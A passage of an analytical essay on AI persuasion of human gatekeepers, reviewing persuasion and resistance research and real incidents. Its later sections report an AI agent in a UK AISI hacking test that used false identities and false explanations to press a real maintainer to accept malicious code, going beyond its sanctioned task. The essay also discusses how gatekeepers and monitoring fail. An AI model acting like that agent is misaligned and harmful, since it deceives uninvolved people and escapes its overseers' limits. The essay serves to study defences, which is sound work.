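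Their main evidence is a comparison of the average number of claims and the average persuasive effect in 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with versions of the AI. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounts for 89% of the variance in effect between the groups. The relationship is about equally strong among the human groups alone and the AI groups alone. Adjusting for the number of claims nearly eliminated the difference in effect between humans and the unrestricted AI.

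The listeners' ratings also fit this account. People who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, both by about 12 points compared with the unrestricted AI. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. The slowed AI also seemed more human, but this didn't make it more persuasive.

The pattern across the thirteen group averages may have other causes, because an AI that makes more claims also writes more and replies faster. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, but they didn't vary the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, so each human claim may persuade more. Chen and colleagues found no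 link between persuasion and the use of sources and numbers in their American experiments.

Even if the account is right, it doesn't explain why more claims persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener, or that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A gatekeeper could learn to ignore the number of arguments, but it would be much harder for her to resist an AI that tries dozens until it reaches one she can't answer.

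The logarithmic scale also matters for predicting what more capable systems could do, because it means that each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and the AI gained 4.2 points from it, or

4.2 / 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points per doubling.

Gaining another 4.2 points in the same way would take about 114 claims. In a 14-minute conversation, that is one every seven seconds, faster than anyone could consider them. This is a rough extrapolation from two data points, but it suggests that if the AI's lead comes only from the number of claims, producing text faster won't make models much more persuasive in conversations like these. A far more persuasive AI would need to choose better arguments or find some other approach.

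### False claims went unnoticed

Participants in these experiments were very bad at noticing when their partner said something false. An automated system checked the persuaders' claims, and the researchers afterwards asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the share of false claims and this suspicion was 0.05, which means the share of false claims accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in how dishonest the partner seemed.

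False claims were about as closely associated as true ones with both persuasion and the feeling of having learned a lot. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). Some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate.

Participants in a paid chat about public policy had little reason to look anything up, so these results don't show how often a careful gatekeeper would catch a false claim by checking it. But they suggest that she should check claims even when nothing feels wrong. According to Levine, people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious, and false claims rarely made these participants suspicious.

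### Asking for real money

Changing an opinion costs people no money, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Participants had a £1 bonus, any part of which they could give to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or, in the control group, to an AI about something non-political. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, because earlier work had found that this moved people to act more effectively than conversations packed with information.

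Talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p, compared with the control group. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points, or about 7p, so the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers working for a cause they knew well. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

Much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, while the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 points higher. A gatekeeper's decision is often yes or no, so the 6.0-point difference is probably more relevant.

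Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the £20 test applies here too, and losing part of a £1 bonus is an even smaller sacrifice. The result shows that AI can beat professionals at getting people to act on a cause that most would call good. It is weak evidence about how well AI can get people to do something they would regret.

### What was left after ten months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated their opinions a second time, typically ten months after the conversation but in some cases only five. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI had kept about 14% of its effect, whereas 36–42% remained after one month in the 2025 experiments. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1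 bonus about four and a half months after the original conversation, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

The small remaining effect is even harder to attribute to politeness than the effect that remained after a month. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster. If the AI had persuaded people by flooding them with text and leaving them no time to think, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did, but it didn't. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the humans' remaining effect was very uncertain and the follow-up was not preregistered.

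Persuasion fades, which helps an organisation that reviews its permissions. If an AI persuaded someone in January to grant it continuing access to a database, she would probably have drifted most of the way back to her earlier view by November, and might refuse to renew the permission then. That assumes the AI hadn't spoken to her about it since. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may talk to an AI many times, and say they don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

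### How far the results support Altman

If superhuman persuasion means persuading better on average than the best humans, these experiments largely support Altman's prediction for typed conversations with strangers. The AI clearly outperformed skilled human persuaders who had money at stake and time to prepare, both in changing opinions and in getting donations.

It is less clear that the researchers found the best human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Their persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and someone the listener already knows and trusts might have an advantage that no AI has yet matched. The experiments also used only text. A person speaking face to face may gain from rapport and standing, although the few large studies so far suggest that video adds little.

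The participants had volunteered for online surveys, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may react differently. Many took part several times, though the AI also led in their first sessions. None had made up their mind to refuse, as a determined gatekeeper would have. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that donating £1 is a low-stakes decision and that the results may not carry over to more serious ones.

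If superhuman persuasion means being able to persuade anyone of anything, the experiments do not support Altman's claim. A 14-minute chat won over a remarkable 48% of initial opponents, but the other 52% were not persuaded, even though they had nothing to lose by agreeing. OpenAI's critical level in 2023 required a model to get almost anyone to act against their own interest, and these results fall far short of that.

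Altman also claimed that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" superhuman general intelligence. It's too early to tell whether he was right, because people in late 2026 still disagree about whether AI has reached even human-level general intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could still be right, mainly because nobody in these experiments had to act seriously against their own interest. But the results weaken their argument for it. If trained humans had already been close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, the AI should not have beaten all of them by several points just by writing more and faster. Defenders of the prediction now have to argue that self-interest makes people much harder to persuade, so that an advantage in arguing about policy matters little when the listener has something to lose. A fair test would have to pay people for resisting, as some quiz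 experiments have done by rewarding correct answers while an AI argued for wrong ones.

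## Does being determined to refuse protect a person?

Most people in the experiments on AI persuasion had little reason to resist, and they usually didn't know that the AI was trying to change their minds. A determined gatekeeper knows what the AI wants and decided to refuse before it started arguing. She also has something to lose by giving in, and outside a game she can usually end the conversation. None of the experiments gave people all of these advantages, but psychologists have studied some of them separately for decades.

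### What a warning does

Forewarning means telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined several decades of experiments on it. In 17 studies, people who were warned before receiving a persuasive message were less persuaded than people who received it without a warning. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations, or about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale if people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

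Warned people still moved toward the message on average, though less far than unwarned people. Seven studies also had a group who received neither the warning nor the message, and people who received both ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than that group.

Warnings reduced persuasion much more when the subject mattered to people. In six experiments, researchers compared warnings about subjects of high and low personal importance, for example by telling students that their university would introduce a new policy immediately or years later. The warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the subject mattered and by 0.01 when it didn't.

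Wood and Quinn suggest that a warning increases resistance by leading people who care about a subject to think of arguments for their own side before the persuader starts. Several smaller comparisons support this. In three studies, participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning had no detectable effect. In three others, participants wrote down their thoughts before the message and showed resistance of 0.64 standard deviations. On subjects that mattered to people, a delay of two to ten minutes between warning and message also increased resistance.

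This is encouraging for a gatekeeper who cares about the outcome and has time to prepare, but less so for an approver with a long queue of minor requests, who is much like the students who heard about a distant policy while busy with something else. The evidence is also old and uneven. One of the six experiments had only ten people in each group, and the effect of a warning on topics that mattered ranged from 0.17 to 2.70 standard deviations. The persuaders delivered a fixed message and couldn't reply to objections. An AI can, so a prepared objection may protect less well against it.

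Some warnings may even backfire. Wood and Quinn found that people who had been warned but had not yet heard the message had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards its view. The shift was larger when people expected an expert, and larger still when they heard that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive. Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect to give in would rather agree early than feel gullible later. The Stanford Center on Longevity therefore cautions that a warning that emphasises people's gullibility may make them more susceptible.

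The early agreement seems to have been superficial. It disappeared when the researchers told people the message had been cancelled, and it didn't make warned people easier to persuade once they heard the message. Still, it is a reason not to prepare gatekeepers by telling them that nobody can resist a superhuman AI.

### Warnings about AI persuaders

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested warnings by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. It rose by 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

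The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. Knowing the chatbot's goal did help. Participants who had seen its instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a much vaguer warning, that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the shift in people's political views by 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the absolute reduction was small, about 2 points out of 100 on average. Neither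 experiment had a group that talked about something neutral, so some of the measured shift may have happened without any persuasion. If so, the warning removed more than 48% of the real persuasion.

The largest reduction came from warnings during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. After the third exchange, half of them began to see labels that flagged manipulative replies and explained the tactics and the hidden goal they might serve. Belief in the view the AI was promoting rose by 15.3 points without the labels and 3.3 points with them.

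People who saw the labels moved only 3.3 points towards the AI's objective on average, but the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.6 points. The minority who moved a long way matter most to anyone relying on gatekeepers. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 12% of the people who saw the labels moved 30 points or more towards the AI's objective, compared with about 28% of those who didn't. Some of this is random variation in how people use a rating scale, so the true share who moved that far is probably smaller.

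These studies also don't show whether a warned person becomes better at telling good advice from bad or just harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is a good sign. But the AI in their experiments always argued for an assigned side, and Smith and colleagues gave everyone a manipulative adviser, so nobody could do worse by ignoring good advice. A fairer test would also give some people an honest adviser, as the warden experiment did, and check whether they still took good advice.

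All of these participants also had to keep talking for a minimum number of exchanges. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that in a real campaign people could ignore the chatbot or leave early, so the experiment can't show whether a warning makes people stay away. For someone who has nothing to gain from the conversation, leaving is the simplest defence, and the AI-box game forbids it. People who knew the chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than people who knew nothing (3.4 compared with 3.0). They seem to have responded to the warning by arguing. That may be a mistake with a very capable AI, since each objection shows it what the person still doubts.

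### Practising resistance

A warning only lets people know that persuasion is coming. Inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961, also gives them some practice. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that he compared it to vaccination. Meeting weak versions of the opposing arguments first prepares people to resist stronger ones. Researchers have recently applied the idea to misinformation, for example with a game in which players take the role of someone who spreads it.

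According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable content from unreliable, without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies with 7,286 participants, people who had practised recognising emotional manipulation got better at spotting it, but no better at judging what was true unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from posts and articles, which don't adapt to the reader as a chatbot does.

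In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training. They then had 42% lower odds of giving in to persuasive AI agents than a control group. If half the control group gave in, about 37% of the trained group would have (0.58 / 1.58 ≈ 0.37). The trained participants rated the agents as, if anything, slightly more persuasive than the control group did. People can therefore find an AI persuasive and still turn it down, which is what a determined gatekeeper may have to do.

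### Quiz takers paid to be right

People usually face no penalty for holding a wrong political opinion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers, which gave them a reason to resist bad arguments. In the first study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on general knowledge, common illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted during the quiz with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the software secretly assigned the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders also earned money for success.

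The quiz takers had only a mild warning. They knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

| Partner | Answer the partner argued for | Questions answered correctly | Difference from working alone (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude | Right | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human | Right | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude | Wrong | 55.1% | −15.1 |
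| Human | Wrong | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. When it argued for wrong answers, quiz takers lost about a fifth of the correct answers they would have given alone (15.1 / 70.2 ≈ 22%), compared with about a ninth when a human misled them. So a financial interest in being right did not stop people from being misled. But every quiz taker had this incentive, so we can't tell from the study how much worse they would have done without it. The sums at stake were also small, and admitting a mistake on a trivia question doesn't hurt anyone's pride.

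An earlier version of the paper covered only Claude and gave a simpler picture of AI superiority. The latest version adds a second study, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and concludes that the advantage of language models is "conditional rather than universal". DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall or when arguing for right answers, but it was when arguing for wrong ones. People followed it to a wrong answer 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for human persuaders. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude, because the human persuaders came from the earlier study and the researchers could compare only question types that both studies used.

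The models also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did equally well throughout. On the first question, people went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human, but this lead shrank by about 1 point with each further question. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and shrank by 0.8 points per question, so it had nearly disappeared by the tenth.

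The decline came almost entirely from the questions on which the models argued for wrong answers. People seem to have noticed that the AI was unreliable. Those who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and people who were that confident may have known more. But the result fits the shrinking lead, and it suggests that people can become more resistant to an AI they catch misleading them.

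An approver can learn in the same way only if she finds out when the AI was wrong. The quiz takers sometimes already knew the answer, but someone who approves a change to unfamiliar software may not discover for months, if ever, that the AI misled her.

### Complying without being convinced

A gatekeeper can also give in without changing her mind. The best-known evidence comes from the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram began at Yale in 1961. An experimenter told each participant to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, and to make it 15 volts stronger each time. The other person was an actor, and the shocks weren't real. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter gave a series of set replies, such as "the experiment requires that you continue". In the first published version, 26 of 40 men went on to the last switch, at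 450 volts.

Many of Milgram's participants plainly didn't want to continue. They sweated, trembled and protested, but kept pressing the switches. Psychiatrists Milgram asked beforehand predicted that about one person in a thousand would go on to the highest shock. Like the gatekeepers who lost the AI-box game, they badly underestimated how often people would give in.

In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment but stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the actor first demands to be let out, because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone on to the end. Burger told people several times that they could leave and keep their $50, but 70% of the 40 people in his main condition were ready to continue. The figure in the matching version of Milgram's experiment was 82.5%, a difference that could be chance. When another 30 people first watched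 someone else refuse, 63% were still ready to continue.

These people may not have been obeying orders against their own judgement. When Burger and his colleagues studied the recordings, they found that the experimenter's most direct order, that participants had no other choice, never got anyone to continue. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have argued that people went on because they believed in the research and wanted it to succeed. If so, the experimenter had convinced them that the study mattered, though not that the shocks were harmless. Other critics have doubted whether all of Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real.

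Milgram's experiments are a limited comparison mainly because the experimenter was in charge, whereas an AI has to ask the gatekeeper for permission. The experimenter was also in the room. When he left and gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants continued to the highest shock, and a text channel seems closer to the telephone. None of the participants had decided in advance to refuse, and they had only seconds between shocks. They also raised the shock in 30 small steps, while releasing a confined AI is a single large decision.

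Some approvers are more like Milgram's participants. If a company has told its staff to rely on an AI, the AI has some of the company's authority, and a person who refuses its requests may feel that she is obstructing her employer. Access often grows a little at a time, so an approver may never face a request that looks much worse than the last. In these cases, she has to be willing to say that a request is wrong, as well as sure that it is. Seeing someone else refuse doesn't always help, since most of Burger's participants carried on after watching one person do so. But in one version of Milgram's experiment, two apparent fellow participants refused to continue, and only 10% of the real participants went to the end.

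### Refusing an argument that one cannot answer

A gatekeeper could avoid most of these problems by deciding that no argument from the AI will count. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) defends refusing to accept an argument even when you can't find anything wrong with it, though this looks irrational because people normally ought to accept such an argument. He at first agreed with a friend who complained that too few people change their minds after hearing a valid argument, but then decided that it would be a terrible idea if more people did.

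His reason came from reading books of eccentric history. He found one such book completely convincing, then found the rebuttals equally convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other such writers had theories that seemed just as well supported but contradicted one another, so they couldn't all be right. He concluded that on subjects like these, he could infer almost nothing about whether an argument was true from finding it convincing. He thinks it is sensible for someone in that position to keep the ordinary view and not act on the argument, even if they can't answer it.

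The case for a rule of refusing whatever the AI says is stronger when the AI is very capable, because its convincing arguments are then almost no evidence that release is a good idea. The gatekeeper doesn't have to win the argument, keep up with it or pretend that it is weak, but she does have to apply the rule to every argument, including the argument that her situation is an exception. Such a commitment is evidently easier to make than to keep, since Datawitch had planned simply to refuse and still released the AI after four hours.

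The cost is that a gatekeeper whom no reason can move can't approve what deserves approval. The quiz experiment gives a rough idea of when it pays to listen. Claude argued for the right answer about half the time, and the quiz takers who talked to it got about 68.8% of the questions right on average, slightly fewer than the people who worked alone. With an adviser like that, they would have done about as well by ignoring it. Listening would have paid if Claude had been honest more often. If *p* is the share of questions on which the adviser argues for the right answer, the gains and losses balance when

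12.2 × *p* = 15.1 × (1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 55%.

This calculation assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If a wrong approval did 100 times as much harm as a right one did good, the second term would be 100 times larger and the break-even point would be about 99%. Someone who approves requests from a coding assistant, when those requests are honest and useful nearly every time, is probably above her break-even point and would be foolish to ignore the assistant's reasons. Someone deciding whether to release an AI that may be dangerous has far more to lose and can't be confident how often it is honest, so she should probably ignore its arguments altogether.

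A gatekeeper can decide in advance what would change her mind, and accept only evidence that the AI could not have produced or shaped, such as tests by people who have never talked to it. Refusing then does less harm, because a deserving request can still succeed by another route. But independent tests take time, and the AI may be the only source of information for some requests, such as one for immediate access to prevent an accident. A gatekeeper with this rule will sometimes reject a true warning, and she has to accept that before the conversation begins.

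### Two hundred attempts

Even a gatekeeper who refuses nearly every time may not be safe if the AI can keep trying. Suppose that the average attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. If every attempt on every person has that chance, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

But the same average could come from people who differ widely. Suppose 5% of people would yield with a probability of 10% on each attempt, and the other 95% would never yield. The average is still 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10), but 200 attempts on one person have only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, because only 5% of people can yield, though 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed on one of them. If the AI can approach 20 people, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them can yield (1 − 0.95^20).

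| | Everyone yields at 0.5% per attempt | 5% of people yield at 10% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success, one attempt on each of 200 people | 63% | 63% |
| At least one success, 10 attempts on each of 20 people | 63% | 48% |
| At least one success, 200 attempts on one person | 63% | 5% |
| Chance that the next attempt succeeds after 20 refusals by the same person | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| People out of 1,000 who yield within 20 attempts | 95 | 44 |

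If everyone has a small chance of yielding each time they are asked, an organisation should limit how often the AI can ask. If a few people can yield and the rest can't, the number of people who can approve a request alone matters more, and sharing the work among 20 gatekeepers would increase the risk that one of them yields.

A warning's effect depends on whether it makes everyone less likely to yield or makes some people impossible to persuade. If it halved everyone's chance of yielding to an attempt, from 0.5% to 0.25%, the AI's chance of success over 200 attempts would fall only from 63% to 39%. If it turned half of the people who could yield into people who never would, the AI's chance of success against one gatekeeper would fall from 5% to 2.5%. The 2026 experiments show that warnings reduce the average movement in opinion by roughly half or more, but not which of these effects warnings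 have.

An experiment that makes one attempt on each person can't distinguish the two cases, however many people take part, because both predict the same number of successes. Researchers would have to try repeatedly with the same people and record who yields and when. If everyone has the same small chance of yielding, the success rate stays at 0.5% however often people have already refused, and the total number who have yielded keeps climbing. If only a few people can yield, the rate falls quickly and the total levels off at about 5%. Researchers could also have the AI try again with those who had yielded once. Their chance of yielding again would be 10% if only a few people can yield and 0.5% if everyone has the same chance.

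The quiz experiment offers a little evidence that some people are easier to persuade than others. Individual quiz takers went along with Claude on anywhere from 10% to 100% of the questions. Some of that spread is chance, since nobody answered more than ten. If everyone had gone along with Claude with the same 67.5% probability each time, the standard deviation between people would have been about 15 percentage points, but it was 20. So people did differ, though not as extremely as in the second case, and giving in on a trivia question is different from granting something one has sworn to refuse.

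A falling success rate would still be ambiguous, because people may learn to resist. The quiz takers became harder to mislead as they saw more of the AI, which would produce the same decline even if everyone had started out alike. To separate learning from initial differences between people, researchers could bring people back later to talk to a different AI. If some of those who refused throughout the first series then yielded, their earlier resistance came partly from distrust of the first AI.

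The most useful participants would have a firm rule and something real to lose, but they would also be the hardest to study because presumably few would yield. Even if 300 such people all refused, the true rate of yielding under the same conditions could be as high as 1%, since a 1% rate would still produce 300 refusals in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

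## Have AI systems persuaded real people with something to grant?

Experiments can't show how people behave when they could hand over something truly dangerous, because no researcher would let them. Real incidents might, but there are very few. In the clearest one, an AI agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. Two older cases often come up in arguments about AI persuasion. In 2022 a Google engineer became convinced that a chatbot was a person, and in 2025 OpenAI brought back a model that its users missed. In both cases people acted on an AI's behalf, but there is no good evidence that the AI was trying to make them do it.

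| Case | What was wanted | Who could grant it | What they did | Was the AI trying to persuade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's tests, July 2026 | Acceptance of malicious code | The project's maintainer | Refused | Yes |
| Blake Lemoine and LaMDA, 2022 | Recognition of a chatbot as a person | Google | Rejected the claim and fired Lemoine | No good evidence of it |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | The return of a withdrawn model | OpenAI | Restored it for paying users | No, its users were |

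### The maintainer who refused malicious code

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well seven AI models could hack. Agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves over many steps, had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop such models from helping hackers. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, one agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent needed a maintainer's approval and used false identities to press for it.

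The agent sought the approval as a step towards solving the challenge. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or to leave outsiders alone, and UK AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to conclude, wrongly, that they could succeed only by going beyond what AISI intended. But some agents went beyond it even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

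It is less clear whether the agent treated the maintainer as a real person. It called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In an AISI follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated replies and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even with all 16. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. Whether the model believed the maintainer was real matters a great deal for judging the model, but less for judging the gatekeeper, who faced the same pressure either way.

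AISI later tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and two models never did. Because the targets were simulated, these rates don't measure how often real people would give in.

Reuters (2026) found that the maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had been looking for projects to contribute to. Demir posted a warning on the project's page, and two accounts run by the agent replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong. He said these "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", but he held firm after he asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, and it confirmed his suspicion. The project's creator eventually agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons".

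The agent tried to persuade two people. Demir had nothing to grant, but only he has described how the arguments affected him, and they worked for a while. Reuters couldn't reach the creator, and nobody has publicly established whether the creator would have refused without the warning. The warning that the code was malicious came from a stranger with nothing to gain. In Levine's theory, that is the kind of trigger that makes people stop presuming honesty.

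However fluent the agent's explanations were, people could also settle the argument by examining the code. According to UK AISI, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. The gatekeeper in an AI-box game has no file to examine, because the question there is how an AI would behave after its release.

The maintainer's task was close to ordinary sign-off, since open-source maintainers routinely receive proposed changes from strangers and want to accept the good ones. This maintainer had no reason to know that an AI was involved, and even Demir took the agent for a human hacker. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. The agent's use of false identities was closer to impersonation than to persuasion, but its false explanations of why the code was harmless were manipulation.

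This refusal therefore gives little support to the idea that a determined person can hold out alone against an AI. It is better evidence that a group can stop a bad request when the evidence can be checked and someone checks it. Demir's use of Claude resembles the experiment in which a second AI privately warned people about the first, except that Demir had to think of asking Claude.

### How many attempts there were

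AISI's figures can make the evidence look larger than it is. It ran the challenge 122 times and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. But many of the 19 actions weren't attempts to persuade anyone, and most came from a single sustained effort by one agent, which pressed the maintainer and also messaged other people directly. AISI found no resulting harm.

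Some attempts failed for reasons other than a human refusal. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) says that Mythos 5 didn't solve the challenge in any of the runs where it overstepped, and attributes this to a mixture of human vigilance, the defences of the platforms it used, and running out of tokens, the allowance of text a model may process. A run that ends because the tokens run out doesn't show whether the people the agent was working on would have given in. UK AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding.

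In the same weeks, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and Anthropic's models breached three organisations. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, AISI pointed out that neither case involved deceiving people, and that the earlier AI deception documented by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was aimed at automated graders. That leaves roughly one publicly documented case of an AI deliberately pressing a real gatekeeper without being instructed to.

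### The engineer who thought a chatbot was a person

Blake Lemoine's job at Google included testing LaMDA, a chatbot the company had not released, for discriminatory or hateful language. Over months of conversation he came to believe that it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent a document making the case to Google executives, who looked into it and rejected it. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to the Washington Post and published a transcript. Google put him on leave, then fired him in July for breaking its confidentiality policies.

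Lemoine said LaMDA wanted Google to ask its consent before experimenting on it and to treat it as an employee rather than as property. Only Google could grant that, and it refused. But Lemoine himself could advocate for LaMDA and disclose material Google wanted to keep private. He did both, and lost his job. An approver who did as much for an AI with access to something dangerous would be a serious problem.

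The case for calling this deliberate persuasion is weak, because LaMDA's replies seem to have followed whatever its partner assumed. In the published transcript, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient and asks whether that is true, and it agrees. When the Washington Post's reporter asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said it had behaved like a robot because she had treated it like one. He may be right, but that undermines his conclusion, because a system that claims to be a person only to people who expect it to is not consistently trying to be recognised as one. Google had trained LaMDA to give sensible, specific and interesting replies, which is enough to explain a moving answer to a leading question.

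Still, Lemoine did change his mind. He said LaMDA had even argued him out of his view of one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. An AI can persuade someone without intending to, so LaMDA probably did persuade him, but there is no evidence that it chose its words to get something from him.

Lemoine was also an unlikely person to be taken in, since he worked on these systems and his task was to look for faults in this one. He said he reached his conclusion as a priest rather than as a scientist. Colleagues who knew how LaMDA worked mostly disagreed with him, so technical knowledge protected most of them but not him. Someone who believes that an AI is a person has a reason to help it whatever it asks for, and may think that refusing would wrong it. A rule against accepting the AI's arguments might not protect a gatekeeper from this belief, because she could come to it without hearing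 any argument for release.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others wrote about it as a lost friend. Within about a day Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within a week. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake, and said people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technology.

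This is the only one of the three cases in which the people who could refuse a request granted it. But human customers did the persuading, and OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to listen to them. Restoring a model that had been on sale the week before also cost little and was easy to reverse. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned to make itself hard to remove, or that anyone at OpenAI changed their mind because of something it had written.

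The attachment probably came in part from training. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. A developer that adjusts a model towards whatever people like will tend to produce one that some of them object to losing. This can happen even if the model has no goal of its own. The objections can still affect a decision-maker much as a lobbying campaign would, so the case is relevant to anyone who may have to switch off a popular AI.

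OpenAI eventually refused, withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests. It said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. The company had given way when many paying customers objected and held out when few did, which fits a business decision better than a gatekeeper captivated by the model. People's attachment to GPT-4o had given OpenAI a reason to keep it, but other reasons could outweigh that one.

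### Which cases come to light

One refusal is weak evidence of how other people would respond. An AI that could persuade 95 maintainers in 100 would still fail with five, and AISI's agent might have met one of those. The maintainer might also have been unusually well protected, since many small projects have no one like Demir reading the proposed changes.

AISI discovered the attempt on the maintainer only after its security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems and investigated. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents' actions in real time. Demir had caught the attack independently, but he thought the attacker was human until AISI contacted him. If the agent's operator had kept no logs, or hadn't wanted to publish them, the failed attack would have been attributed to an anonymous hacker.

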